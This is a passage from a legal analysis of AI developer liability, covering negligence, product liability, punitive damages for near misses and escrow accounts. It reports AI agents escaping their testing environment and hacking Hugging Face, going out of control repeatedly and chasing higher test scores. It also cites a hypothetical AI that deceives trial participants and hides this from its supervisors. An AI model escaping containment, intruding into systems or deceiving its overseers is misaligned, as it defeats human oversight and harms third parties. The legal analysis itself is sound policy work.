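Courts also require proximate cause, a connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm that is close enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. D would argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause and that he alone should be held liable for the blackout.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to accept this defense only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers have themselves warned about serious misuse, so it would be hard for them to call it unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits socially undesirable or hard to administer. States could divide over AI in the same way.

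Strict liability may not cover harm that a third party causes deliberately. Under the Restatement (Second), a defendant remains liable when a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct sets off the harm, but the list omits deliberate conduct. The best precedent for claimants may be *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable for damage to surrounding buildings, because such a crime was not extraordinary enough to excuse them.

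Kierans and colleagues would borrow a rule from nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to take adequate security measures. They conclude that AI companies should be responsible for downstream harm even when someone else misuses their systems. The nuclear rule as they describe it is narrower, because it applies only when security was inadequate. Using it for AI would bring back the dispute over whether the company took enough care, which strict liability is meant to avoid.

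A Florida federal court is considering a similar question. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the attacker. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denied liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

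D would find the argument about factual information harder to use, because its agent carried out the intrusion itself. D's knowledge of the user would also matter. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. If D's monitoring had flagged the grid attacker, a jury would be unlikely to believe that the attack was unforeseeable.

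The ARCH Act rules out a defense based on the model's autonomy but doesn't say whether criminal misuse is a defense. Tsalidis lists among the Act's purposes a remedy that doesn't depend on proving the "absence of human control", which suggests that a human attacker's involvement should not defeat the claim. The claimants could add that only the clause on open weights limits liability to reasonably foreseeable harm. D would answer that the Act declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and that the common law includes proximate cause. Adding a sentence to the Act stating that a third party's crime is no defense would settle the question.

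### Losses without injury or damage

Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business. A restaurant closes and its waiters lose their wages, although nobody is hurt and the building is intact. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's own property. Courts usually refuse to compensate it in accident cases.

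In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory, which had to empty a half-finished batch from its furnace and could not process four more. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on that batch, but nothing for the £1,767 of lost profit on the other four, which was 70% of the factory's loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles.

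An invented breakdown of the $10 billion shows what this rule could do to the claims against D.

| Loss in the invented blackout | Amount | Usually recoverable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths and injuries | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Damaged grid equipment | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Spoiled food, ruined materials and other damaged property | $1 billion | Yes |
| Lost sales, output and wages with no injury or damage | $8 billion | No |

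D would owe $2 billion. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, D's expected cost falls from $100 million a year to $20 million. Halving that chance would save D only $10 million a year, although it would save society $50 million. The exclusion weakens D's incentive to reduce the risk even though D could afford to pay for the whole blackout.

In event B, if the trillion dollars in losses divided in the same way, $200 billion would be recoverable, which is still twice what D has. D would lose all its assets with or without the rule. But people with injuries or damaged property could recover up to 50 cents on the dollar, instead of the 10 cents they would get if they had to share D's money with every closed business.

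Judges defend the rule partly by citing the number of possible claimants. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", and this can affect claims for physical injury too. During the New York blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old man fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building, and he later sued the electricity company, Con Edison. Another case had established that the company was grossly negligent, but in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) New York's highest court rejected his claim against it because his landlord was the customer for electricity on the stairs. A court that feared crushing liability could therefore also reject some of the claims marked "yes" in the table.

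There is also an economic argument for the rule. Someone who can't buy a refrigerator during the blackout may buy it the following week, or from a shop in the next town. The first shop then recovers the sale or another shop gains it, so making D pay for every lost sale would charge it more than the blackout cost society. This justifies counting lost sales carefully, but it only weakly supports ignoring $8 billion of them.

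Legislatures can change the rule. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets claimants recover profits lost because a spill damaged property or natural resources, even if they don't own what was damaged, so a fishing crew can recover profits lost to polluted water. The ARCH Act is less clear. The blackout would meet its threshold for disrupted infrastructure, and D would be liable for "all catastrophic harm". The closed restaurant could argue that "all" includes lost sales. But the Act defines catastrophic harm as harm that results in a disruption of infrastructure, and the restaurant lost sales because of the disruption. A state that wants D to pay for lost business should list it expressly.

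### Product or service?

If the ARCH Act or a similar statute does not apply, product liability is the claimants' most likely alternative to negligence. They would have to prove that D's model is a product and that it was defective. The chatbot cases have started to test the courts' usual view that software is not a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, had encouraged him. Her case was the first to allege bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot, according to Loughran and Jones's *Artificial intelligence on trial*, an analysis for Moody's insurance data business. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, as Bloomberg Law's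 *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported.

Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in its conversations and let Garcia bring product claims about missing features such as age verification and a way to report problems. A similar distinction appears in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants.

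The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

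Both companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Developers therefore still dispute the classification. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product in the Florida State cases. Google argues in a California case that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the next rulings may come from San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which combines lawsuits from several California counties. The lawsuits concern OpenAI's GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact, according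 to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, a post by lawyers for the claimants.

Most of these claimants are users or their families. The estate of Suzanne Adams is closer to the victims of a blackout, because it is suing over harm to someone other than the user. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her (Fortune, 2025). A separate federal lawsuit concerns the son's suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it while the estate's state case continued (Daily Journal, 2026). Both lawsuits include strict liability claims.

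Under Conway's reasoning, the victims of the grid attack could call a missing safeguard against attacks on industrial equipment a design defect, and could sue D as a component manufacturer if another company had built the agent. But in the chatbot cases, the victims or their families usually know which chatbot was involved and can look for its conversations. The rulings so far don't cover how to find the model behind an anonymous attack or whether to compensate a million closed businesses. The ARCH Act avoids the product question for catastrophic harm because claimants don't have to prove a defect, but the question would remain for smaller accidents.

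### Free speech and Section 230

D might argue that the First Amendment protects its model's output as speech. In Garcia's case, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that at such an early stage. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that the companies had failed to show why words strung together by a language model count as speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision unfortunate and criticizes Conway's reasoning. The issue has come up again in the Florida State litigation, where a widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026).

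A developer that won that point could still be liable, because the law has never protected all speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which D would not concede. The grid victims can answer more simply that an agent that opens a circuit breaker is operating machinery, even if chatbot conversations count as speech. D's defense would be stronger if the model had only explained the method to the user.

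No statute can remove a constitutional defense, but legislators can reduce the risk by basing liability on what an agent does. The ARCH Act covers a model's recommendations as well as its actions and doesn't mention speech.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of other people's content. In 2026, a California judge relied on it to dismiss claims against Google over third parties' fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its store, although the claimants may amend their case, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. AI companies have generally not raised Section 230 in chatbot cases, Loughran and Jones observe, probably because their models help create the disputed content.

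If D's agent wrote the code that shut down the grid, Section 230 would be unlikely to protect D. D would have a better argument if the agent had only found a hacker's manual online and passed it on unchanged. A New York appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Patterson v. Meta*, holding that social media companies kept their protection even though their algorithms had recommended violent and racist posts to a mass shooter. Congress could exclude AI systems from Section 230, but a state cannot, so the defense would remain even in a state that adopted the ARCH Act.

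### Records that show what went wrong

The defendant would hold most of the evidence on causation. American claimants can demand a defendant's documents before trial, which helps only if the documents exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to show their internal documentation to regulators, but not to victims. The revised Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by letting courts order disclosure. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

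Kierans and colleagues want developers to create better records. They base this on aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires documentation that traces software throughout its life cycle. A frontier developer would record the capabilities and risks it expected before training, any unexpected abilities that emerged, and the reasons for its decisions about risk. Outside auditors would examine the model's internal workings during development. Each major release would also have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

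For the grid attack, these records could show whether D knew that its model could break into industrial control systems, which safeguards it had tested, and who accepted the remaining risk. They would be valuable evidence of foreseeability and, in a negligence case, of fault. But they would not show that D's model had attacked this grid. The court would need operating logs that identify the account and model version and record the user's instructions and each command the agent sent. D could keep such logs for models on its own servers, though this would reduce its users' privacy. If the attacker had downloaded an open model and run it on his own computer, D would have no such logs.

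A model's own account of its behavior is weak evidence of what it did. The political commentator Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware, alleging that its AI had falsely accused him of serious crimes. His evidence included the AI's statement that it had produced false claims about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he called unreliable. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed because Delaware claimants need only allege conceivable facts at that stage, though a trial would require better proof.

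Kierans and colleagues expect documentation to benefit developers too, because it lets a careful company prove that it acted responsibly. Such proof helps a developer defend a negligence claim, but under strict liability D's logs might only help the claimants prove causation, the one element they lack, so D would have a reason to keep as few logs as possible. A strict liability statute should require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and presume causation against any that don't, but the ARCH Act contains neither rule.

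### Victims in other countries

If the grid also serves customers in Canada, they can sue D in the American state where it has its headquarters. Foreign families are already doing this in the chatbot cases. The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October over his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A Canadian mother had already sued the company in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports.

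American judges can decline such cases if a foreign court would be more suitable. After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, thousands of Indian victims sued the American company Union Carbide in the United States. A federal judge in New York sent their claims to India in 1986, and the company settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

A court that keeps the case must decide which country's law applies. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. American courts weigh several factors, including where the injury happened and where the defendant acted. A California judge might therefore apply Canadian law to a Canadian shopkeeper's claim, even if California had passed the ARCH Act.

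The Act applies if the harm affected the state or its residents, or if the model was available in or accessed from the state. Read literally, the second condition would let Ohio apply its statute to a blackout wholly in Ontario merely because D sells its model in Ohio. D would challenge that, since the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate events elsewhere. The Act also overrides contract terms that choose a court or a governing law in advance. This would help D's customers, but most people who lose power in a blackout have no contract with D.

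The Canadian victims could instead sue at home. If they won, they would need an American court to recognize the judgment before they could collect from D's American assets. Most states recognize foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or the procedure was unfair.

Collecting damages would be much harder if the attacker had used a model from a foreign developer with no American assets. Victims could win under the ARCH Act and still need a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment, which a state legislature cannot order it to do. A state could require foreign developers to keep money in the United States as a condition of selling their models in the state, but the ARCH Act does not require this.

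## Punitive damages for near misses

Even a strict liability statute would leave $900 billion of the harm from event B uncompensated. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for this uncompensated harm through near misses, which are incidents that cause limited harm the developer can pay for but show that a much larger harm could have happened. The victims would receive compensatory damages for their own losses, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

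Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore get $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

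### The formula

A system can injure many people in different ways, so courts would need a rule for dividing the punitive damages. Weil provides one in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*S* is the punitive award to one claimant. *N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. *CP* is the claimant's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer could expect the system to cause.

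The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. *EP* is an elasticity. It is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

Event B leaves $900 billion unpaid and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so D's *N* is $900 million a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a related near miss, in which D's agents break into another company's systems and do $50 million of damage. *CT* is then $1 million a year. If the system causes no other harm, the punitive award is $900 million × 50, or $45 billion.

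D would expect to pay 2% of that, or $900 million a year. Added to the $100 million a year D already bears for event B, this equals the full expected cost to society. The precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of event B would now save D $500 million a year, so its managers would buy it.

The elasticities matter if D's system also causes unrelated harm. Suppose its wrong medical answers do another $1 million of damage a year, and improving those answers would not make event B less likely. Without the last fraction, injured patients would receive half of the expected punitive damages. The fraction reduces their share to zero, and the hacked company still gets $45 billion because its elasticity of 1 is twice the average.

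Weil's drug trial example leaves out the probability of the near miss. The $2 billion award is right only if the deception was certain to come to light. If the chance of discovery was 10%, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been $20 billion. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *CT* from the harm a system has done, which would repeat the mistake. D would then owe $900 million after a near miss, at an expected cost of only $18 million a year.

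### Would the Constitution allow a ratio of 900 to 1?

The award against D is 900 times the compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court has held that the Due Process Clause limits such awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a buyer a repainted car as new. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times his loss. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties applied to similar misconduct.

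The Court was stricter about the ratio in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). According to the insurance commentator Zalma, it rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensatory damages, and indicated that awards above a single-digit ratio would seldom be constitutional. With a ratio of 9 to 1, D would pay at most $450 million in punitive damages, which is 1% of the amount it should pay. Its expected cost would fall from $900 million a year to $9 million.

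State courts have some room to go higher. According to Insurance Journal (2005), the California Supreme Court rejected a uniform single-digit test in two cases, effectively lifting the ceiling. But in one of those cases, *Simon v. San Paolo*, the court still cut a $1.7 million award to $50,000, ten times the compensatory damages.

Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. The most useful to his argument is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The main opinion gave the example of a man who fires into a crowd and by luck breaks only a pair of glasses. D's $45 billion award would look modest if judges compared it with the trillion dollars of harm from event B.

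*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes that comparison difficult. The Court said that the potential harm had to be harm to the claimant, and that juries could not directly punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The hacked company would have suffered only a tiny part of the harm from event B. This rule may be a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because nearly all of *N* is harm to strangers.

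In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that juries usually have wide discretion over damages. They have less discretion over punitive damages, because under *Cooper v. Leatherman* (2001) appeals courts decide for themselves whether a punitive award is constitutional. Zubrzycki (2020) examines this and other federal limits.

### Recklessness, and what a statute could change

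Punitive damages usually require proof of malice or recklessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct or approved it. D could be strictly liable for a break-in even if no one at D behaved badly, in which case the victims would receive only compensation.

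Weil thinks claimants will rarely be able to prove recklessness in AI cases. He argues that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone can deter too little, and that for uncompensable risks it deters too little however careful the developer was. State courts could therefore drop the recklessness requirement. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would be a major change across all of tort law, which is a good reason to leave it to a legislature.

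A statute could confine the change to frontier developers. It could allow punitive damages without recklessness, require courts to use the formula, and override state caps such as Florida's, which generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. Weil also proposes that legislation send part of each award to an AI safety fund, because a company might otherwise welcome a break-in that cost it $50 million and brought it a $45 billion award.

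Legislation would also strengthen the constitutional case. The Court in *Gore* was concerned that BMW had no fair notice of how severely it might be punished, and a published formula would give D that notice. But legislation cannot override the Due Process Clause, and judges might still strike down punitive damages of 900 times the compensatory award. A state could instead collect the money itself as a civil penalty, although the Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. Trout prefers to charge developers a fee in advance, based on their risk.

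The ARCH Act would do little for near misses. A break-in that causes $50 million of damage and injures nobody is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold, so the victims would have to rely on ordinary law unless the break-in significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

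Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not want to sue. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). In August Delangue said that talks were going well and that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits (iXBT, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026).

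The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It seeks no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The nonprofit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that prevents companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

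California followed on 16 November with the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties for the two named OpenAI entities would total $400,000, though the court might count violations very differently. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it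 out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

These lawsuits could change OpenAI's behavior, but a court could not add near-miss damages in any of them because none includes a claim for compensation for a victim. Weil's rule would give companies like Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue.

To decide whether the attack on Hugging Face was a near miss, a court would have to determine how likely a catastrophe was when the tests began. The escape alone would not prove that the chance was significant. The claimants would say that better containment and monitoring would have prevented the attack and would also make an attack on a power grid less likely, so the elasticity is high. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had missed signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that its public models have safeguards that it had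 removed for testing, and that the agents were looking for data to improve their test scores, which is very different from attacking a hospital.

A statute could borrow the words "easily could have caused" from Trout's definition of Critical AI Occurrences, but it would need to define "easily". It could set a minimum probability, or cover any incident in which a system that has shown catastrophic capabilities in evaluations acts outside its developer's control. The second definition would be easier for a court to apply, but it would include many incidents that were never close to disaster.

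If California proves that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, a victim could also argue that the company was reckless because it consciously disregarded other people's safety. Weil may therefore have been too pessimistic about proving recklessness, at least for accidents during testing. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

Frequent near misses would make the ratio less of a problem. If D had 80 a year, each award would need to be only $11.25 million. If each near miss caused $1.25 million of harm, the ratio would be 9 to 1. But some losses of control harm nobody outside the company, and when there are outside victims, they may never discover the intrusion. If only one victim in 80 sued, D would have to pay that victim $900 million to face the same expected cost.

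### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would estimate *N* from model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it and the probability that a capable system would take it. Multiplying both probabilities by the harm and adding up the results for all the routes gives a lower bound, because evaluators will not think of every route. The court would use the information that D had, or should have had, when it trained or released the model. It would not raise the estimate merely because the near miss later happened.

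These probabilities could outweigh everything else in the case. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected cost of $80 billion, almost ninety times D's *N* for event B. But no test can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million.

Trout expects courts' estimates of the risk to be improvised and to vary widely. He thinks developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work. Weil answers that regulators also need to estimate the risk to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also thinks juries can make large errors without ruining the incentive, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction.

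This last reply works only for awards that D can pay. Suppose one jury in ten awarded $450 billion and the other nine awarded nothing. The average would still be $45 billion, but D could pay at most $100 billion, so its expected cost per near miss would be $10 billion. Awards that varied this much would weaken deterrence even if the average were right.

### Suppressed warnings and catastrophes without any

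D could also respond by making near misses rarer without making event B less likely, for example by training its agents to avoid clumsy break-ins that victims notice. Weil's formula offsets this at first, because *CT* falls and the award for each remaining near miss rises. He writes that such measures would not reduce a developer's expected punitive damages unless they eliminated payable harm. But because D's assets are limited, the offset fails much earlier.

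| Chance of a near miss per year | Award needed | Most that D can pay | D's expected cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $9 billion | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 2% | $45 billion | $45 billion | $900 million |
| 0.9% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $900 million |
| 0.5% | $180 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $900 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |

If D reduced the chance of a near miss from 2% to 0.5%, it would save $400 million a year while event B remained just as likely. The elasticities would not prevent this, because they only divide the punitive damages among kinds of injury. Weil accepts that precautions against small harms might do little to prevent large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

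Negligence law already gives developers a reason not to study their own systems, and near-miss damages would give them a reason to keep quiet about what they find. According to The ALI Adviser, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tort liability discourages developers from both investigating risks and disclosing them. He considers this especially harmful because society depends on developers to discover new risks. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies' own disclosures. If each disclosure could lead to a $45 billion award, D's lawyers would advise saying as little as possible. A legislature could require developers to report near misses and reduce punitive damages for those that report promptly, but regulators would need a way to find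 incidents that developers hid.

Some catastrophes may give no warning. In Weil's drug trial example, the system reveals its bad behavior over something small, but a more capable system might behave well until it could do something much worse. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that near-miss damages would not work for such risks.

The number of near misses per catastrophe limits how large a catastrophe the scheme can deter. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable value, but with ten they would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks. D has 20 near misses for each event B, so awards of up to $100 billion each could cover about $2 trillion of unpaid harm, enough for event B but not for a catastrophe ten times its size. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil suggests considering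 government approval of models before release, as with new drugs.

### Can D insure against punitive damages?

Weil's proposal also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026). An insurer would then have a reason to refuse cover to a reckless developer. But California and New York do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, because a wrongdoer who passes the bill to an insurer escapes punishment. Other states, including Delaware, allow insurers to pay them, and some large companies buy separate cover for punitive damages in Bermuda.

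If D could not insure the $45 billion award, its premium would reflect only the $50 million of compensatory damages, and the insurer would have little reason to consider event B. The usual objection to insuring punitive damages is weak here, because the award is meant to price risk, and a premium that rose with the risk would do the same. A statute that allows near-miss damages without recklessness should therefore also allow insurers to cover them. Insurers might still dispute ordinary claims under policy wording on "expected or intended" injury, although National Law Review suggests the usual rules of interpretation favor the policyholder.

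Even with legal permission, there would not be enough insurance. Weil told Filan that policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. He would start by treating harm above a fairly low limit as uninsurable and raise the limit for any developer that proved it could cover more. If D secured another $100 billion for the victims of event B, the unpaid harm would fall to $800 billion and the award for a near miss to $40 billion.

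## Escrow accounts: setting money aside before any harm

A court award helps the victims of event A only if D still has $10 billion when they collect, which may be years after the accident. Regulators of mines, reactors and cigarette makers therefore demand financial assurance, which is proof in advance that there will be money to pay for harm. An escrow account is the most direct form, because D would hand over the money before releasing its model. D could also buy a guarantee from a bank or surety company, take out insurance or, where the law allows it, just promise to pay.

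### Designing the account

American tobacco law provides a detailed model. In 1998 the leading cigarette makers settled with the states and agreed to payments tied partly to their sales. Companies outside the settlement could have undercut them, made quick profits and disappeared before their customers fell ill. Washington State Legislature's *National Uniform Tobacco Settlement*, a 1999 statute, therefore requires these companies either to join the settlement or to pay into escrow for every cigarette they sell in the state. One of its stated aims is to prevent them from "becoming judgment-proof before liability may arise".

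| Question | Washington's tobacco rule | A possible rule for D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much? | A fixed sum per cigarette | $10 billion, the cost of event A |
| When? | By 15 April of the year after the sale | Before release, with a top-up after any payment |
| Who holds it? | A bank with at least $1 billion of assets and no tobacco affiliation | Several custodians with no ties to D |
| Who can claim? | Mainly the state, for costs such as medical care | Anyone with a valid claim for harm from D's model |
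| What releases it? | A judgment or settlement | The same, plus interim payments after an official finding |
| When does the rest go back? | After 25 years | Ten years after D withdraws the model, if no claims are pending |

The tobacco deposit grows with sales. According to the Utah State Tax Commission's *NPM Escrow Rates*, it rose from just under 1 cent per cigarette in 1999 to 4.6 cents in 2025, or 92 cents for a pack of twenty. A sales-based charge suits cigarettes because the harm builds up with each one smoked. But Event A could happen in the first week after a release, when an account funded by D's sales would be almost empty.

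Washington's deadline also lets a company sell cigarettes for a year or more before it deposits anything. As an additional safeguard, Louisiana has required these companies since August 2013 to post a surety bond or its cash equivalent, and to prove they have done so at least ten days before each quarter, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Non-Participating Manufacturer Bond*.

D should be allowed to deposit only assets that would keep their value after an accident. If it deposited $10 billion of its own shares and they fell by 80%, the victims would have $2 billion. Shares in other AI companies might fall too. The California Attorney General's *Approved Tobacco Escrow Agreement* refers to Treasury securities and money market shares, which are much safer. The custodians should hold such securities separately from their own assets, because federal deposit insurance generally covers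 only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The contract should also stop a custodian from using the account to recover a loan it has made to D.

The Arkansas Attorney General's *Model Escrow Agreement* divides a tobacco company's account into a separate sub-account for each state. This would work badly for AI, because nobody knows where event A will happen. If D's $10 billion were split equally among fifty states, victims of a blackout in one state could draw on only $200 million. A single national account would avoid this, but the administrator would need a rule for sharing the money when claims exceeded it. Paying whoever won in court first would reward speed, so the administrator could instead pay injured people before businesses and reserve some money for late claims.

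The refund rules need as much care as the deposit rules. Washington originally let a company take back any deposit above the state's fixed share of what the company would have owed nationwide under the settlement. If that share was 2%, a company that sold only in Washington would have deposited roughly everything it would have owed nationwide, and could have reclaimed about 98% of it. The legislature closed this loophole in 2003 by refunding only the part of a deposit that exceeded the payments that would have been due on cigarettes sold in the state.

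A company that doesn't make its deposit faces a penalty of up to 5% of the missing amount per day, up to a total of 100%. For a knowing violation, the limits are 15% per day and 300% in total. If D failed to deposit the whole $10 billion, the lower penalty could reach $500 million a day. But fines have little effect on a company that has run out of money. Washington can also ban a company from selling cigarettes for up to two years after a second knowing violation. A regulator should be able to suspend D's model as soon as the account falls short.

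### What $10 billion in escrow would cost and achieve

Suppose the account earns 4% a year and D's investors expect a return of 12%. D would give up 8% of $10 billion, or $800 million a year, which is eight times the expected harm from event A.

This probably overstates the cost for a company with a lot of idle cash. For example, given the reserves Anthropic reported in June 2026, moving $10 billion of Treasury bills into escrow would cost the company little until it needed the money for something else. Investors should also accept a lower return on Treasury bills than on money spent training models. A start-up that had to raise the deposit from new investors would probably incur more of the estimated cost.

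The escrow would add almost nothing to D's incentives. D could already pay for event A, and in event B it would lose its whole $100 billion with or without the escrow.

A smaller developer, F, has only $1 billion of assets, so event A has an expected cost to F of $10 million a year. If F funds a $10 billion escrow, it could lose the full $10 billion, and its expected cost rises to $100 million a year. Halving the probability of event A is then worth $50 million a year to F, up from $5 million. Escrow can therefore improve deterrence considerably, but only for a firm that could not otherwise pay for the harm and can still raise the money for the escrow.

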